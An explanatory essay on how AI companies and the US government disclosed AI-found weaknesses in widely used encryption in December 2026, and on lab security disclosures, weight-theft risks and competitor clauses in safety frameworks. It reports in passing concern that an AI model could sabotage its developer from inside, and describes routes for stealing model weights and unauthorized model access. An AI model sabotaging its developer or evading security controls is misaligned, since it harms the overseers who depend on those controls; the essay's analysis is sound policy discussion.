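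## The December 2026 encryption warning that named no algorithm

In early December 2026, the US government and two AI companies announced a danger to encryption but withheld the method, roughly as the biosecurity board had first wanted for bird flu. They also declined to say which kind of encryption was weak. An outside expert worked out a likely answer from the accompanying advice on the day the government issued its warning.

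### From full papers to a bare warning

In July Anthropic had published two cryptographic results found by Claude Mythos Preview. One was an attack that halved the effective key size of HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, which let a computer check who sent a message. The model found the attack in about 60 hours of work. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets US civilian encryption standards, was considering HAWK for a future standard. The other result was a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither put anyone at risk, because nobody had deployed HAWK and the full version of AES was unaffected.

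Anthropic released papers on both results, demonstration code for the HAWK attack, and the model's reasoning at the key step of the AES work. It disclosed that each result had cost roughly $100,000. It had told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and given advance copies to the US government and industry. Anthropic also asked what researchers should do if a model found a serious flaw in encryption that people actually use, and said academia, government and industry would have to answer that together.

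The next publication was also harmless, but it caused more alarm. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to*, recounts that in November Anthropic privately showed several cryptographers new results about lattices. Lattices underlie the main post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand future quantum computers. On 26 November the journal Nature ran a story speculating about a devastating breakthrough. Then a website appeared for a new Cryptography Incident Review Group, listing eminent cryptographers and promising a statement. People took the group's existence as a sign of catastrophe.

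Anthropic published the lattice papers on 30 November, and the review group found no practical threat. According to SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), using the result would require a quantum computer larger than the universe.

Also on 30 November, The Information reported that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had told researchers to stop using AI on mathematics that might break encryption. The report, quoted at length in *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (int08h, 2026), listed the subjects to avoid. These subjects covered the mathematics behind nearly all public-key encryption, old and new, so the list gave outsiders little idea which part was vulnerable.

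On 2 December, the White House cyber office (ONCD), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency (CISA) warned in their *Joint Statement from ONCD, NSA, and CISA on Recent Advances* that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption in use. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA, which breaks foreign codes and also protects the government's own secrets, separately told the owners of national security systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum encryption. Eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, endorsed the advice.

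On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or "exact discovery timelines".

| | July | 30 November | 5 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak algorithm | HAWK and a cut-down AES | Lattice cryptography, in theory | Not named |
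| Threat to encryption in use | None | None in practice | Not immediate |
| Method | Published | Published | Withheld |
| Who heard first | HAWK's designers, academics, government and industry | Several cryptographers | The US government |

### Valsorda's inference

Most public-key encryption on the internet still uses one of two older families, RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography. RSA relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. Elliptic-curve cryptography relies on a different problem and needs shorter keys. The most common curves, P-256 and Curve25519, are 256-bit, and P-384 and P-521 are larger. A big enough quantum computer could break both families.

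The NSA keeps lists of the algorithms it approves for national security systems. Its 2015 list allows RSA and the larger elliptic curves, while its newer list requires post-quantum algorithms. In its 2 December advisory, the agency told operators to record every algorithm they use and to look particularly for any on neither list. It gave examples and recommended stopgaps for systems that can't move to post-quantum algorithms yet.

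In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026), Filippo Valsorda, who maintains the cryptography code of the Go programming language, compared the examples with the stopgaps.

| Algorithm | The NSA's advice | Valsorda's reading |
|---|---|---|
| ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the main post-quantum standards | Move to these | Sound |
| RSA with 3,072-bit keys | Acceptable stopgap | Perhaps safe for now |
| P-384 | Acceptable stopgap | Perhaps safe for now |
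| P-256 | Look for it, as one of the "elliptic curves other than P-384 or P-521" | Probably weak |
| Ed25519, which uses Curve25519 | Look for it, under the name EdDSA | Probably weak |
| Pairing-based cryptography | Look for it | A further hint, because it mostly uses groups of about 256 bits |
| DSA and old Diffie-Hellman groups | Look for them | No hint, because they are nearly extinct |

Valsorda first reasoned that the attack must run on ordinary computers. The news came from AI companies, and a new quantum method would not be a significant threat without much better quantum computers, which no agency had mentioned. He then ruled out the post-quantum standards because the NSA was telling everyone to adopt them, which left the older algorithms. Apart from the nearly extinct ones, those on the NSA's list mostly worked at a size of about 256 bits. The list did not include RSA or the larger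 curves. He concluded that 256-bit curves were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought".

The NSA said operators could use a hybrid, which combines an older algorithm with a post-quantum one, although it had previously recommended against hybrids. Valsorda took this as a sign of great hurry. He also suggested that the phrase "immediate and widespread" might mean the attack was barely practical, so only a few organisations could afford it.

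This is inference by exclusion, as in the Halden example. But the imaginary company could have left out its reassurance about the other sites without harm, and the NSA could not have done the same with the older algorithms. It could have hidden the weak one by treating them all as equally suspect, but an operator who cannot install post-quantum signatures for another year needs to know which older algorithm to use in the meantime.

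### Other readings of the same list

Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, trusts Valsorda's judgement but is less convinced. NSA guidance from 2025 already specified P-384 and RSA with keys of at least 3,072 bits, so Hurst would have expected the same choices with or without a new attack. The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi similarly argued that the NSA had dropped P-256 from its approved algorithms a decade earlier, so leaving it out again was weak evidence. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, adds that the NSA typically recommends only one algorithm from each broad family, and that leaving one out doesn't mean the agency thinks it insecure.

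If the NSA would have written the same list anyway, the list isn't evidence for or against a new attack. This is a strong objection to the middle of Valsorda's argument, though his conclusion could still be true. The hurry also has other explanations. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) points out that the NSA's newer rules had a deadline on 1 January. Hurst thinks the government is hurrying because it knows how slowly it changes its systems. It set a December 2009 deadline for one internet security upgrade, and some federal web domains still lack it.

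Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, confirmed that Cloudflare "were briefed on something", and his advice to engineers covered "anything that uses RSA or Elliptic Curve cryptography", according to posts quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026). Many readers understood him to mean that RSA was affected, which is hard to reconcile with the NSA's advice to use it as a stopgap. He may only have meant that both families must eventually be replaced, which was already true before the briefing. Wang (2026), citing the Financial Times in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, says the discovery does not affect RSA.

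I would be a mistake to weigh Prince's remark as if it were analysis.

 Readers gave it weight because he had inside knowledge, but they couldn't tell how carefully he had chosen his words.

Investors had even less information. Elliptic curves protect most cryptocurrency wallets, and Constantin reported in *Prince* (2026) that bitcoin fell to a two-year low. The warning may have contributed, but prices fall for many reasons, and traders who sell on a rumour have no special knowledge of P-256.

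### Whether anyone has confirmed it

By 8 December, neither the agencies nor the two companies had publicly named the weak algorithm, so Valsorda's conclusion remains an inference. Parts of his reasoning have held up. Anthropic and OpenAI said on 5 December that the weaknesses did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and were unrelated to the lattice papers. Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technical officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the discovery "new" and "valid". His agency said it concerned other algorithms now in use, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026).

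The best evidence about P-256 itself is Google's decision to restrict its use in Chrome. In *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026), published on 3 December, the Chrome team announced that the browser would stop trusting certificate authorities' P-256 keys from 15 March 2027, and urged website operators to stop using P-256 for their own keys. Google did not say that anyone had broken the curve. But fear of quantum computers alone would not explain the decision, because they also threaten RSA and P-384, which Chrome will continue to accept.

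Bruce Schneier wrote the same day that a "reliable source" had told him P-256 was broken. He said he did not know the details, and warned that cryptographers use "broken" differently from other people. They may call an algorithm broken when an attack is faster than it should be, even if the attack is impractical. His report rests on one anonymous source, but together with Google's decision it makes Valsorda's conclusion more likely than the NSA's list alone did.

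Google's announcement also shows why the name of a weak algorithm is hard to keep secret. Certificate authorities can't replace their P-256 keys unless someone tells them to, and the replacements will appear in the public certificate logs.

Valsorda's conclusion shows attackers where to look but gives them no method, and it probably helps them less than the official warning did. P-256 was always an obvious target because it is so widely used, but the news that a model had found a real weakness gave attackers a new reason to try. Project Zero's early notices give attackers a similar hint, but replacing an encryption algorithm takes much longer than patching a program.

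### What withholding the dates protects

Anthropic and OpenAI did not explain why they withheld their discovery timelines. The best security reason is probably that a date would help identify the model. If a company said it had found the weakness in June, outsiders could guess which model it was testing then, whether a comparable one was already on sale, and when other developers might catch up. A timeline could also reveal how long the model took to find the weakness. Anthropic published that figure for HAWK in July, along with the cost. If either company published the same figures for an attack on encryption in use, a hostile government would know how much to budget.

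The dates also matter commercially, because they would show which company made the discovery first and by how long. There is no evidence that this influenced the decision, but a reader can't tell a commercial motive from a security one.

Because the dates are secret, outsiders also can't check the companies' claim that they "promptly reported" the weaknesses. Mythos Preview took a week to find its AES attack, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become convinced it was correct. A company could measure the delay in reporting from either the discovery or the end of that check.

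The public also can't judge how quickly the government acted, because it doesn't know when the labs made their discoveries. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies and the administration had been discussing the problem privately since the summer, and that the NSA issued its warning sooner than the companies expected. President Trump had signed an order in June to speed up the move to post-quantum encryption. That order may have been a response to the discoveries if the labs had already made them, but if they made them in the autumn, the government warned the public fairly quickly.

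The companies could have safely published how long they took to report the weakness to the government. A statement such as "We told the government nine days after confirming the weakness" would let people judge whether the report was prompt without revealing the month or the model. Publishing the time between the report and the public warning would be riskier, because anyone could count back from the date of the warning to the date of the report.

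The most serious suspicion concerns the NSA, and only the agency's records could settle it, not the labs' dates. Wang suspects that AI rediscovered a weakness the agency had known about since 2015, when it dropped P-256 from its approved list. This is speculation, and SMBlog describes a more ordinary concern from the same year. The NSA was worried about quantum computers and advised suppliers not to spend much on switching to elliptic curves. Whitehouse's word "new" also counts against Wang's theory, although Whitehouse might not know everything the NSA knows.

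### Time to migrate, and confused defenders

The case for withholding the method is strong. The replacement algorithms already exist, but installing them everywhere will take years, and an attacker with the method could use it in the meantime. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to the new algorithms by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. Spies may also have already recorded encrypted messages to read later. New encryption can't protect those recordings, so every month without a working attack helps keep them secret.

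The case for withholding the algorithm's name is weaker. Hurst argues that organisations don't need to know whether Valsorda is right, because they should move to post-quantum encryption in either case. The name matters even less to ordinary users, and *What This Week's Cryptography News Means for You* (Hoffman-Andrews and Portnoy, 2026) mainly advises them to keep their software up to date. But an organisation with thousands of systems can't replace everything at once. If P-256 is the problem, it should replace that first, and it may be able to use RSA or P-384 for a while. If RSA is weak too, switching to it would waste time and money.

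In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) argues that secrecy left defenders with only scattered clues. NIST, which would normally explain such a problem to the public, published one short statement late on 3 December. The statement named no algorithm, and NIST's home page did not link to it. As Soghoian understood it, the experts who knew more had promised to keep quiet, and they risked losing access to the biggest news of their careers if they spoke. The most useful technical information therefore came from the NSA, which many cryptographers distrust.

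Soghoian fears that companies will rush their upgrades and take important systems down. The public advice gave them several timelines. Within a few days, the NSA told its audience to accelerate immediately, Google set a date in March 2027, two AI companies chose the first half of that year for themselves, and Britain repeated its target of finishing the most important work by the start of 2031. These dates apply to different systems and risks. Without knowing what the labs found, a hospital or a small bank can't easily tell which to follow.

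Others thought the public was reading too much into the warning. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, called it a strategic priority, not a tactical emergency. Experts cited in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but still advised businesses to adopt the new algorithms quickly.

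Knodel thinks people should sometimes wait before communicating at all, and the lattice episode supports this well. Journalists and commentators spent days speculating about a disaster, but there was little left to fear once the review group had published its assessment. Waiting for it would have prevented the scare. The advice is harder to apply to the discoveries behind the 2 December warning, because the experts' assessment of them is secret and nobody has promised a full explanation.

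Soghoian also wants people from outside the intelligence agencies to help decide whether to keep such weaknesses secret. The US government has a process for deciding whether to disclose software flaws it finds, but Soghoian thinks it leans towards secrecy and probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics of encryption. Outsiders could take part without publishing the method. They could ask whether keeping the algorithm's name secret still protected anyone once Google had told certificate authorities to replace their P-256 keys.

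### The reported request to pause

On 3 December The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit any further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency. According to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, the agency made the request weeks earlier, before the rumours began. VandeHei also reports a request to pause, but says it is unclear whether all the companies complied. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the work. Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, reports that the NSA pushed back on the reports on 8 December.

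A pause would mean that fewer people know the method and that a thief could find it in fewer places. But it would also stop the companies from learning whether the attack could get worse, or whether the stopgaps have the same problem. A company also has to tell its staff what to stop working on, and Chen's reported instruction to OpenAI's researchers reached the press.

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued in Fortune on 4 December for careful disclosure without slowing research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Anthropic and OpenAI cited her the next day. They announced no pause, but said they were strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used encryption. Her argument is convincing for research that others can repeat, but weaker against a short pause while a company secures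 its findings, because a rival will usually take longer to make a discovery independently than to steal it.

VandeHei describes the NSA's wider role as something like "a secret regulatory regime", in which the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models. If that is right, a company could record its decisions accurately and still mislead readers about the reasons for them. If it wrote that it had delayed a model for further testing, it would seem to have acted out of its own caution, even if the government had asked for the delay. The company could write that it had acted partly at a government's request without saying what the request concerned. Rivals and foreign governments would still learn that the model had worried somebody, but the company would not be taking credit for a decision it had not made alone.

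## When an AI company publishes the gaps in its own security

The weaknesses behind the December warning were in widely used encryption. An AI company also has weaknesses of its own, and an honest decision record would have to mention some of them. Anthropic disclosed some of its own in May 2025, when it shortened the list of thieves its security was meant to stop.

### The footnote Anthropic changed

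Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, groups safeguards into AI Safety Levels. Among the models that need the third level, ASL-3, are those that could significantly help people with basic scientific training make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. ASL-3 has a deployment standard, which covers misuse by customers, and a security standard, which requires Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights".

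The policy lists the attackers this covers, including criminal hackers, terrorists, corporate spies and Anthropic's own employees. It excludes governments that target Anthropic specifically. The list was the same in the versions of 31 March and 14 May 2025, but Anthropic rewrote the footnote about employees:

| | 31 March | 14 May |
|---|---|---|
| What Anthropic promises | Robust controls against "most insider risk" | Robust controls against "basic insider risk" |
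| Whom it leaves out | "Highly sophisticated" insiders working for a foreign state | All insiders working for a state, and all "sophisticated" insiders |
| What "sophisticated" means | Not defined | Anyone who has access to systems that process model weights, or can request it for a limited time |

Under the new wording, an engineer who works with the weights every day and tries to steal them counts as a sophisticated insider, even if the attempt is clumsy, while an office manager who tries to steal them counts as a basic insider.

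Anthropic gave its reasons in the policy's change log. The danger with weapons comes from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and Anthropic thought this was more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a way of wording requests that defeats the safeguards) than through theft. Few employees could steal the weights, so they added little to the risk. ASL-3 also applies to models that can do the work of a junior AI researcher. With those models, Anthropic was mainly worried that the AI itself would sabotage the company from inside.

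Eight days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 safeguards. The company had not established that the model needed them, but it could not rule this out, so its policy required them.

### What the change log let critics see

In the March version of the policy, Anthropic had promised to publish any change before it took effect and to record it in a change log. It kept this promise, and critics were discussing the new footnote the day after the release. Without the log, most readers would have known only that Anthropic had adopted stronger security.

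Critics disputed both the change and the reasons for it. Nobody outside Anthropic knew how many employees the exclusion covered, because the company had not explained what counted as a system that processes model weights. Criminal gangs often break in by taking over an employee's account, so a company that cannot stop its own engineers may not be able to stop a gang using an engineer's account. A thief might also steal the model for its commercial value and then let copies spread to the large numbers of people Anthropic was worried about.

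The last objection seems logically sound to me, but how much it matters depends on how likely such a theft is.

The log does not show when Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out the need for ASL-3. If it did so before 14 May, the older and stricter footnote applied at that point. Anthropic may have met it, perhaps with temporary measures that were too expensive to keep. Or it may have loosened the rule because it was about to break it. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), a report published with the model, Anthropic wrote only that it had decided to prepare the safeguards some time after launching its previous leading model, Claude Sonnet 3.7.

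A decision record would have included the date of that conclusion. Once Opus 4 was on sale, a thief could not have used the date, and rivals could have learned little more from it than how long Anthropic's final tests took. Outsiders could have used it to check which version of the footnote applied, but not whether Anthropic had complied with that version.

Anthropic called the change "a minor revision" on its page of policy updates. Critics could disagree because they had both texts, but could not make Anthropic reverse the change. Anthropic said in its launch announcement that it would keep improving its defences against more sophisticated insiders, but gave no date.

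### RAND's five levels

It is hard to judge how large a gap Anthropic left without something to compare it with. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the research organisation RAND (2024) proposed a common scale, based partly on interviews with about thirty experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. It lists 38 ways to steal model weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff, and defines five security levels by the attackers that each should stop:

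| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it takes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Ordinary good practice, such as access controls |
| 2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers; outside security reviews |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, corporate spies and insiders | Few people with access; two independent layers of security |
| 4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage; four independent layers |
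| 5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | Complete isolation from outside networks; eight independent layers |

RAND thought nobody could reach level 5 in 2024.

ASL-3 and RAND's level 3 cover similar outside attackers, but level 3 also includes disgruntled employees, and RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders were a significant danger. So by Anthropic's own description, its standard after May fell short of level 3 in protecting against insiders with access to the weights. A reader can work this out without knowing anything about how Anthropic's computers are set up.

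RAND wanted a shared scale because, it argued, companies cannot responsibly publish everything about their security, but policymakers still need to know how well protected a model is. Its measures for level 4 include treating details of the system that protects the weights as sensitive. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, had to estimate where AI companies stood because the companies did not state it publicly.

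A single security level can mislead. RAND warns that strong protection against one kind of attack does not make up for weak protection against another, since a thief needs only one way in. "Level 3, except for employees with access to the weights" is therefore more useful than "level 2" or "level 3" alone. The claim also needs an outside check, because RAND offered its levels as guidance and does not certify anyone.

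RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) adapts the scale to the know-how behind AI models. This know-how is harder to guard because an employee can give some of it away in a short conversation.

### An argument over the word "insider"

In November 2025 Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued there that Anthropic was probably breaking its own policy, in which it had promised protection against corporate espionage teams. Claude runs in data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and a senior executive at one of them could give such a team physical access to the machines. Habryka put the chance that any of the three would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year at only about 6%, but he objected that Anthropic had promised to be ready for one.

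He had combined the policy with public lists of the regions where cloud customers can use Claude, which is a simple case of aggregation. The combination probably gave attackers little new information, since the executives he was worried about already know what is in their own data centres. He had sent Anthropic an earlier version of the argument a month or two before.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections everywhere its models ran and had made no exceptions for these partners. He could not discuss particular partnerships. According to Habryka, Clinton later added that the May change addressed the concern, and Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, said publicly that the policy did not cover this kind of attack.

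That answer works only if an "insider" can be someone at another company. Habryka and the people he consulted had taken the word to mean Anthropic's own staff. He estimated that the broader reading excluded 2,000 to 3,000 people, whereas readers would have expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at the partners had authorised access to the weights. But he acknowledged that he had understood "sophisticated insiders" to mean people with that access. He also said that, even after asking around, he did not know why the policy referred instead to systems that process weights.

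This vagueness kept important information from the public and protected very little. Anthropic could have said whether the exclusion covered its partners' staff and roughly how many people it covered in all. A large number would encourage a thief, but the thief would still need names to bribe or trick anyone. The number matters a lot to everyone else because some of RAND's experts thought model weights could not be secure unless a company cut access to something like the low tens of people, though others thought this unnecessary or impractical.

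Karnofsky said he would push for clearer wording, but also concluded that the policy's level of detail had probably been a mistake. That reaction is understandable, but worrying for anyone who wants companies to publish more. Habryka could accuse Anthropic of breaking a promise only because the promise was fairly specific, and he could not have made the same accusation against a company that had promised "appropriate security".

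Habryka accepted that Clinton could not prove his claim without revealing details that might help attackers. An outside reviewer can sometimes solve this problem. Another participant pointed out that the security firm NCC Group had examined the design of Amazon's cloud computers and found no gaps that would undermine Amazon's security claims. The review gave outsiders evidence beyond the company's own statements, but it did not settle the argument, because Habryka still thought a skilled team with unlimited physical access could get the weights out.

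### What a thief learns from each kind of statement

Anthropic's ASL-3 report describes some of the controls as well as the attackers. Anyone who needs access to model weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires after a limited time. The second approval is a real example of the two-person rule that the imaginary company waived at Halden. Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. A leading model's weights are very large, so a low enough limit would make stealing them slow and easier to notice.

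The statements in the report and the policy differ in how much they would help a thief:

| Statement | What a thief gains | What the public gains |
|---|---|---|
| "We do not claim to stop insiders with access to the weights" | Some encouragement to recruit one | A promise to compare with earlier and later ones |
| "Access needs a second person's approval" | An obstacle to plan for | A rule that employees and auditors can check |
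| "Our limits on outgoing data are preliminary" | A hint that a large theft may still be possible | An admission that the work is unfinished |
| "Halden does not require a second approval until 30 June" | A place, a missing control and a deadline | Little more than the same entry would give without the name |

The first statement is fairly safe to publish because bribing or blackmailing an employee is an old method that a foreign intelligence service would know without reading Anthropic's footnote. Anthropic also has some defence against the employees its security standard leaves out, because the second-person rule applies to them.

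The statement about outgoing data comes closer to helping an attacker. Anthropic wrote that it expected the limits to become low enough "over time", so a careful reader could infer that they were not low enough in May 2025. But Anthropic gave no figures, and a thief would already have to be inside the network to use the hint. The benefit of the disclosure was that readers learned that one of the report's most prominent safeguards did not yet work as well as Anthropic wanted.

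Anthropic also disclosed that its new filters for customers' requests initially covered only biological weapons. Anyone with an account could have discovered this by testing the filters, so it would not have stayed secret for long. Anthropic withheld its detailed account of how someone might use a model to make such weapons, because publishing it might encourage people to try.

### The uninvited users of Mythos

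Anthropic announced its restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access on the day of the announcement and had used the model regularly since. Bloomberg relied on one unnamed person and documents it had seen. According to The Next Web, the group also gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration.

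The group needed things the announcement did not provide, although the timing makes the announcement look like the cause. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor and already had some access (Fortune, 2026). The group apparently guessed the model's web address from the way Anthropic had named earlier ones. Tom's Hardware reported that knowledge from an earlier data breach also helped.

The announcement probably told the group when to look, and it confirmed the model's name, which may have helped them guess the address. But the forum's members were there to hunt for unreleased models, so they might well have found this one anyway. Anthropic could have reduced the risk without hiding the model, by checking its contractors' access and choosing an unpredictable address before announcing it. Because their names were random, Scheitle and colleagues' decoy websites stayed hidden until they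 entered the certificate logs.

Nobody is known to have stolen the weights. According to The Standard's *Anthropic's Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users* (2026), the group used the model where it was running, and not for cybersecurity. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a contractor's systems. The statement doesn't make clear whether Anthropic had noticed anything before Bloomberg asked. As Aitel points out, people often don't know when someone has hacked them.

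The case also shows that Anthropic's original announcement is limited as a safety record. Anthropic told the public that only selected organisations would have the model, but this was untrue for two weeks, and readers learned that from journalists.

### How specific a published exception can safely be

At the end of its ASL-3 report, Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its next steps. This was an admission that it had security exceptions, but Anthropic did not say how many, so outsiders could not tell later whether it had reduced them.

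A company could publish how many security gaps it has and how old they are without saying where they are. For example, it could write, "On 1 May we had 14 open exceptions to our rules for protecting model weights. Three had been open for more than 90 days." A thief who had read Anthropic's report would learn very little from this. The public could see whether the number was falling and ask about the three old exceptions, much as readers of Project Zero's log can ask about flaws that are past their deadlines.

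Small totals reveal more than large ones. If the imaginary company reported no exceptions in February and one in March, a thief would know roughly when the gap had opened and could look for whatever else changed that month. Reporting every six months would make the date harder to work out, but would also slow scrutiny.

Someone outside the company should also check the total, because an exception left off the list is never counted, however old it gets. Anthropic's 2025 policy already provided for ordinary staff to receive summaries of its safeguards reports without the most sensitive information, and for a smaller group to receive a nearly complete version. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, is organised around risk reports and has sections on redaction and on external reviewers' access. A reviewer who could read the full list of exceptions could confirm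 the number and say whether the reasons were good, without naming any of the systems.

Before publishing the details of a closed exception, the company should check whether the same gap is about to open somewhere else. If the imaginary company plans to replace the approval software at Arden and Corrie after finishing at Halden, a thief who read a full account in July would know what to expect at the next two sites.

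## How rival AI companies use each other's published decisions

If a company publishes a security gap or a decision to accept a risk, a rival can cite it as a reason to relax its own safeguards. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory) all write in their safety frameworks that other companies' conduct can affect what they require of themselves.

### OpenAI's competitor clause

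OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical, in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A model at the High level needs strong safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level needs them during development as well. But if another company develops or releases a model at either level without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, and then meet three conditions:

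1. It judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
2. It publicly acknowledges the change.
3. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other company's and shares information to support that claim.

The clause that lets OpenAI relax a rule drew criticism when it appeared. Fortune (2025) quoted the short version from OpenAI's blog post *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which gives the conditions in the next sentence. Those conditions matter, especially the requirement that OpenAI publicly acknowledge the change, because outsiders might otherwise never learn of it.

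Rivals' safeguards can also influence OpenAI's decisions less visibly. Before a release, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of senior staff, judges whether the safeguards are sufficient. It considers, among other things, the "baseline risk" from other companies' models, including any public evidence of how well those companies protect them. A badly protected rival model could therefore make OpenAI's existing safeguards look good enough. OpenAI would not have changed any requirement, so it would have nothing to acknowledge under the clause. It promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, but not how much weight the baseline carried.

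In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. In August it announced that it would revise the framework, so the clause may change.

### What Anthropic and Google DeepMind say about competitors

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy was to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other companies did. Anthropic now separates the steps it plans to take regardless from those it thinks the whole industry should take, and says it can't commit to the industry-wide steps on its own. It argues that if a careful company paused while others carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that Anthropic had always warned in the policy that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

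The new policy contains three commitments about competitors. The first two concern models that could replace Anthropic's whole research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress:

| Situation | What Anthropic will do |
|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures | Match or exceed those measures, delaying if necessary |
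| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

Anthropic may no longer have to keep a promise to wait once a rival publishes a capability result, and it may have to do more because of safeguards a rival has published. Anthropic says it might also pause in other situations.

If Anthropic goes ahead despite high risk across the industry, partly because other companies' models are dangerous anyway, it must analyse the competition in its risk report. If this argument is a major reason for the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the report.

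Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is more permissive. When Google decides whether the risk of misuse is acceptable, it may consider what other publicly available models can do and how well their makers protect them. It reasons that if similar models have few protections, releasing another probably adds little risk. Google may also protect model weights less than its framework recommends, for instance if its protection still matches or exceeds what other companies give similar models. Google does not promise in either case, as OpenAI does, to announce the adjustment and keep its protections stronger than the competitor's.

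The research organisation GovAI worries in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that other companies will use Anthropic's rewritten policy as an excuse to weaken their own. It still thinks being honest about constraints is better than maintaining promises that a company won't keep.

### How one risk acceptance can lead to another

Suppose a rival of the imaginary company has a model about as good as Model K at finding software flaws, with stricter filters that annoy its customers. The published risk acceptance could affect the rival's decisions like this:

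1. The imaginary company announces that Model K's filters stop most dangerous requests but not all, and that it accepts the remaining risk.
2. The rival's safety committee adds Model K to its estimate of the danger that already exists.
3. A product manager argues that criminals whom the rival turns away will simply use Model K, so the stricter filters prevent little harm.
4. The committee agrees, and the rival loosens its filters and publishes a risk acceptance of its own.
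5. A third company can now point to two weakly protected models.

The argument in step 3 can be correct and still lead to a bad result. Suppose 100 criminals try both models. Model K's filters fail against ten of them, and the rival's filters fail against two of those ten, so ten criminals get help. If the rival loosens its filters until they fail against the same ten, the total is still ten, and the rival can truthfully say it did no harm. But before the change, the imaginary company could have cut the total to two by improving Model K. Afterwards, neither company can reduce the total alone, and each can cite the other as a reason not to try.

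OpenAI's third condition limits this only slightly. A company that followed it could let through nine criminals but not ten. The imaginary company could not then cite the rival's filters as weaker than its own, so the two would not keep loosening their filters in response to each other. But companies could still loosen their filters until they were only slightly stricter than those of the least careful company.

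The argument in step 3 also depends on criminals switching easily between models. If some use only one, or if the two models find different flaws, loosening the filters does harm immediately.

The published entry is more useful to a rival for some safeguards than for others. The rival could buy access to Model K on 14 April and test the filters itself, so the entry adds only six weeks' notice and an admission it can quote. But it can't test how well another company guards its model weights, so a published statement may be its only evidence. Anthropic's published exclusion of insiders with access to the weights gives competitors a level of security to match. Google's wording would allow it to make that comparison, though it may not have done so.

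The imaginary company could make its reasoning harder for rivals to reuse by giving reasons specific to Model K. For example, it could write that it accepted the risk because it had given software makers six weeks to prepare and would close suspicious users' accounts within an hour. A rival that did neither could not honestly rely on the same reasoning. Any company that does rely on a competitor's entry should cite it, so that outsiders can trace the reasoning back to the original entry and challenge it there.

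### What the Astra announcements told competitors

OpenAI disclosed a lot about the timing of its Astra model in August and September 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the upcoming model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It had come to this conclusion only the night before.

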